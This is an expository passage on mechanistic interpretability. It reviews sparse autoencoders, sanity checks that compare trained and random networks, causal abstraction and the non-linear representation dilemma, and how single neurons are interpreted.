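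Another reason to expect individual neurons to matter is that the nonlinearity acts on each of them separately. Rotating the inputs to a layer of rectifiers therefore changes what the layer computes. The neurons' axes thus differ from other directions in activity space and form a *privileged basis*. A transformer's main channel, the residual stream, has no nonlinearity of its own. Layers take input from it through weights and add their results back, so rotating it and adjusting those weights to match would leave the network's output essentially unchanged. Directions are therefore a more natural place than single units to look for meaning in the residual stream.

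### Features as directions

Interpretability researchers often use "feature" for both a property of the input and whatever carries it inside the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that this confuses content with vehicle. The hypothesis that features are directions is about vehicles. It proposes that a network carries a content such as "the Golden Gate Bridge" in the amount of activity along some direction, which need not line up with any neuron.

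A *sparse autoencoder* is a tool for finding such directions. It is a small network that researchers train on the activity of a larger one. Its first half computes, for each of its units,

zᵢ = max(eᵢ·x + bᵢ, 0),

where x is the larger network's activity at some layer, and eᵢ and bᵢ are learned. Its second half tries to rebuild x as a weighted sum of directions dᵢ:

x̂ = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ.

Training minimises the error |x − x̂|² plus a penalty on the sum of the zᵢ, so only a few units are active for any input. The first half of the network has the same form as an expansion layer, with many more units than inputs, but training sets its input weights. If the method works, each unit responds to one recognisable thing, and the unit's direction dᵢ is the vehicle that represents that thing.

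Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to the middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million units, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One unit responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text. Other units responded to the same concept in several languages, or to errors in computer code.

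The team looked for two kinds of evidence that such a unit meant what it seemed to. The concept should reliably be present when the unit is active, and changing the unit's activity should change the model's behaviour accordingly. The second test is similar to stimulating a cell in an animal's brain. Some directions passed. For example, turning up features related to deception, sycophancy or bias influenced the model's outputs in ways that fitted their labels. Directions that pass both tests have a much better claim to represent something than a random unit does, because the network responds to them as their labels predict.

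The autoencoders left up to 35% of the variance in the model's activity unexplained, and about 65% of the largest autoencoder's units never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. Templeton and colleagues also said they had no rigorous way to check whether the features faithfully captured the model's computations.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

If an autoencoder's features reveal what a network has learned, the method should give worse results on a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing autoencoders for the trained Pythia language models with autoencoders for versions with random weights. The models range from 70 million to about 7 billion parameters.

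To score a feature, a language model read text that activated it and wrote a short explanation. The same model then received more passages with some tokens marked, and used the explanation to judge which marks were correct. Scores for the trained and random networks were often similar, particularly for the larger networks. In a control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, scores fell close to chance.

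The random control network still turns the same token into a similar pattern each time, and an autoencoder can find that pattern. Heap and colleagues add that if the input is a sparse sum of features, x = Dz, then multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives (WD)z, a sum of the same features along new directions. They found some evidence in toy models that random networks may even make activity look sparser, but did not determine which effect matters more.

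A second measurement did distinguish trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In random networks, features at every depth tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In trained networks, the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers build more abstract features.

An explanation such as "fires on the word *bridge*" can be true of a unit's tuning even in an untrained network. The explanation's score measures how well it matches the unit's responses, not whether anything uses those responses. Pohl and colleagues would count a good match as evidence of sensitivity and specificity. But a random transformer's predictions are useless, so it has no successes that the contents of its units could explain.

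Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model but made the autoencoder partly random. Most of their tests used Gemma 2 2B, whose activity has 2,304 dimensions, and autoencoders with 73,728 units. In the mildest version, each direction dᵢ started at random and could never move more than about 37 degrees from its starting point. This version scored close to a fully trained autoencoder on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), identifying concepts from single units (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72).

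These directions were only partly random, however. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions are almost at right angles, typically with a cosine of about 0.02. A direction that can turn by 37 degrees can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a target initially at right angles to it, so it can learn a great deal about the network. The result shows that an autoencoder can score well without moving its directions far, but it doesn't show that their final positions are unimportant.

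Two harsher versions each froze one half of the autoencoder. In one, the input weights were random and frozen, so each unit's preferences were fixed in advance, and training adjusted only its threshold and the weights of the second half. This is almost exactly a random expansion with a trained linear readout. It explained 60% of the variance in the model's activity, compared with 85% for the fully trained version. About 30% of its units still scored above 0.7 on interpretability, where 0.5 is chance, and some seemed to respond to abstract things such as words for measurements and quantities. The fully trained autoencoder averaged 0.90, so learning the input weights did make units more interpretable. But a unit can have a clear label without learned input weights, because the activity it samples is already well organised.

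The editing test shows how a random set of directions can look causally meaningful. It aims to make the model treat Paris, for example, as a city in Japan while leaving the language spoken there unchanged. Researchers first train a mask that selects which units to alter. With 73,728 units available, the mask can assemble a suitable combination even if no single direction corresponds to "country". Much of the result comes from this learned selection, just as much of a decoder's result comes from its learned readout when the basis is unlabelled. The version with frozen random input weights scored 0.63, below the trained one but well above zero.

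Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, autoencoders of all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three designs found only 7 to 9% of the features and the fourth found 43%. They present these results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of the method itself.

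The replacement test has a parallel in autoencoders. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, report work in which separately trained autoencoders found different individual features but much the same subspaces. If that holds widely, the labels of single features depend partly on the autoencoder's random starting point, and a group of directions may be a better candidate for the network's own vehicle. Williams and colleagues are less concerned by such variation, arguing that there may be no single correct way to divide a network into parts, and that the best division depends on what researchers want to explain or control.

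### Maps that can find any algorithm

Interventions seem to avoid these problems because they test what the network uses. A popular approach, *causal abstraction*, tests whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers propose an algorithm with an intermediate variable, such as whether the first two items match, and train a map that locates the variable in the network's hidden activity. They then run the network on one input, but replace the activity that supposedly carries the variable with the corresponding activity from another input. If the output changes as the algorithm predicts, the network passes the test.

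*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that this test is uninformative if the map can be any invertible function, because under certain assumptions such a map can align any network that solves a task with any algorithm for that task. The two main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different hidden states, and that every possible output has some hidden state that produces it.

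The four coloured shapes illustrate why. Suppose a layer has a distinct state for each object, but the network has learned nothing about matches. A sufficiently flexible map can compute the matches itself, by rearranging the states so that one coordinate equals "match" or "no match". After an intervention changes that coordinate, the inverse map can send the result to whatever hidden state makes the network give the desired answer.

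The researchers showed that this happens in practice. In one task, a network received two pairs of items and had to judge whether both pairs matched or neither did. With a flexible map, interventions on an untrained network gave the predicted answer more than 80% of the time. In another task, Pythia models had to complete text ending in a phrase such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person mentioned. With the flexible map, interventions on randomly initialised models, which can't do this task, gave the predicted answer 100% of the time.

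Accuracy stayed near 50% for an algorithm that required the map to store the whole first item, apparently because the map was not powerful enough. The theorem also doesn't establish whether a map learned from limited data will work on new inputs. Still, the successes on random networks show that an intervention can't establish what a network represents unless something restricts how its activity is translated into contents.

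By contrast, a linear map came close to perfect alignment in the largest Pythia model tested, with 410 million parameters, only after full training, and the alignment improved roughly as the model learned the task. This is some of the best recent causal evidence for features as directions, because a random network of the same design fails the test. But it depends on the assumption that networks use linear formats, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some concepts have nonlinear ones.

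The problem comes from the philosophy of computation, where critics long ago worried that almost any physical system could count as carrying out almost any computation if the rules for mapping one to the other were loose enough. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept that this problem extends to content. On the view they discuss, a state gets its content from its causal role in an algorithm, so looser rules about mappings lead to too many representations.

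### Neurons with a meaning of their own

Some hidden neurons can be interpreted without a map. In 2015 Andrej Karpathy reported single neurons in a language model that carried meaningful information. Hu and colleagues cite 2020 work by David Bau and others, who found interpretable units in image networks and showed that manipulating them changed the networks' behaviour. Zhong and Andreas's measurements also suggest that training doesn't affect all directions equally. In their language models of width 512, the ten most variable units in each intermediate layer held between 6% and 16% of the variance when the whole network was trained, but about 3% when the interior was random. Ten units chosen at random would hold about 2%. High variance alone doesn't show that a unit is meaningful.

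Labeling a neuron as mixed or selective can mislead. Adler and colleagues mention a neuron in CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, that responds to pictures of spiders and to the written name "Spider-Man". They treat it as an example of disparate concepts in one neuron, but it might look pure if described by a broader variable, as with the cell that responded to spoken and written praise. A cleanly selective neuron may also be unimportant. Ari Morcos and colleagues found in 2018 that a unit's selectivity was sometimes a poor guide to how much the network's performance depended on it.

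Even in a network simple enough to understand completely, it may take a pair of neurons to represent a variable the algorithm uses, although each neuron has a clear preference of its own. Geiger and colleagues describe a network whose first two hidden units compute max(x₁ − x₂, 0) and max(x₂ − x₁, 0), so that "x₁ and x₂ are equal" corresponds to the two units having the same value. With inputs of 0 and 1, the first unit fires only when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, and the second only in the reverse case. Suppose x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, so the units' values are 0 and 1, and a researcher wants to insert "equal" from a run in which both inputs are 0. Replacing only the first unit's value changes nothing, since it is 0 in both runs. Replacing both values has the intended effect.

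Silencing neurons one at a time can also mislead researchers about what they do. According to Hu and colleagues, when researchers disable an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) in a language model, later components can partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. A small effect may then mean that the rest of the network adjusted, and a large one may reflect the disruption more than the component's normal function. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of vehicle (a neuron, a direction or a whole population) as a hypothesis to test separately for each behaviour.
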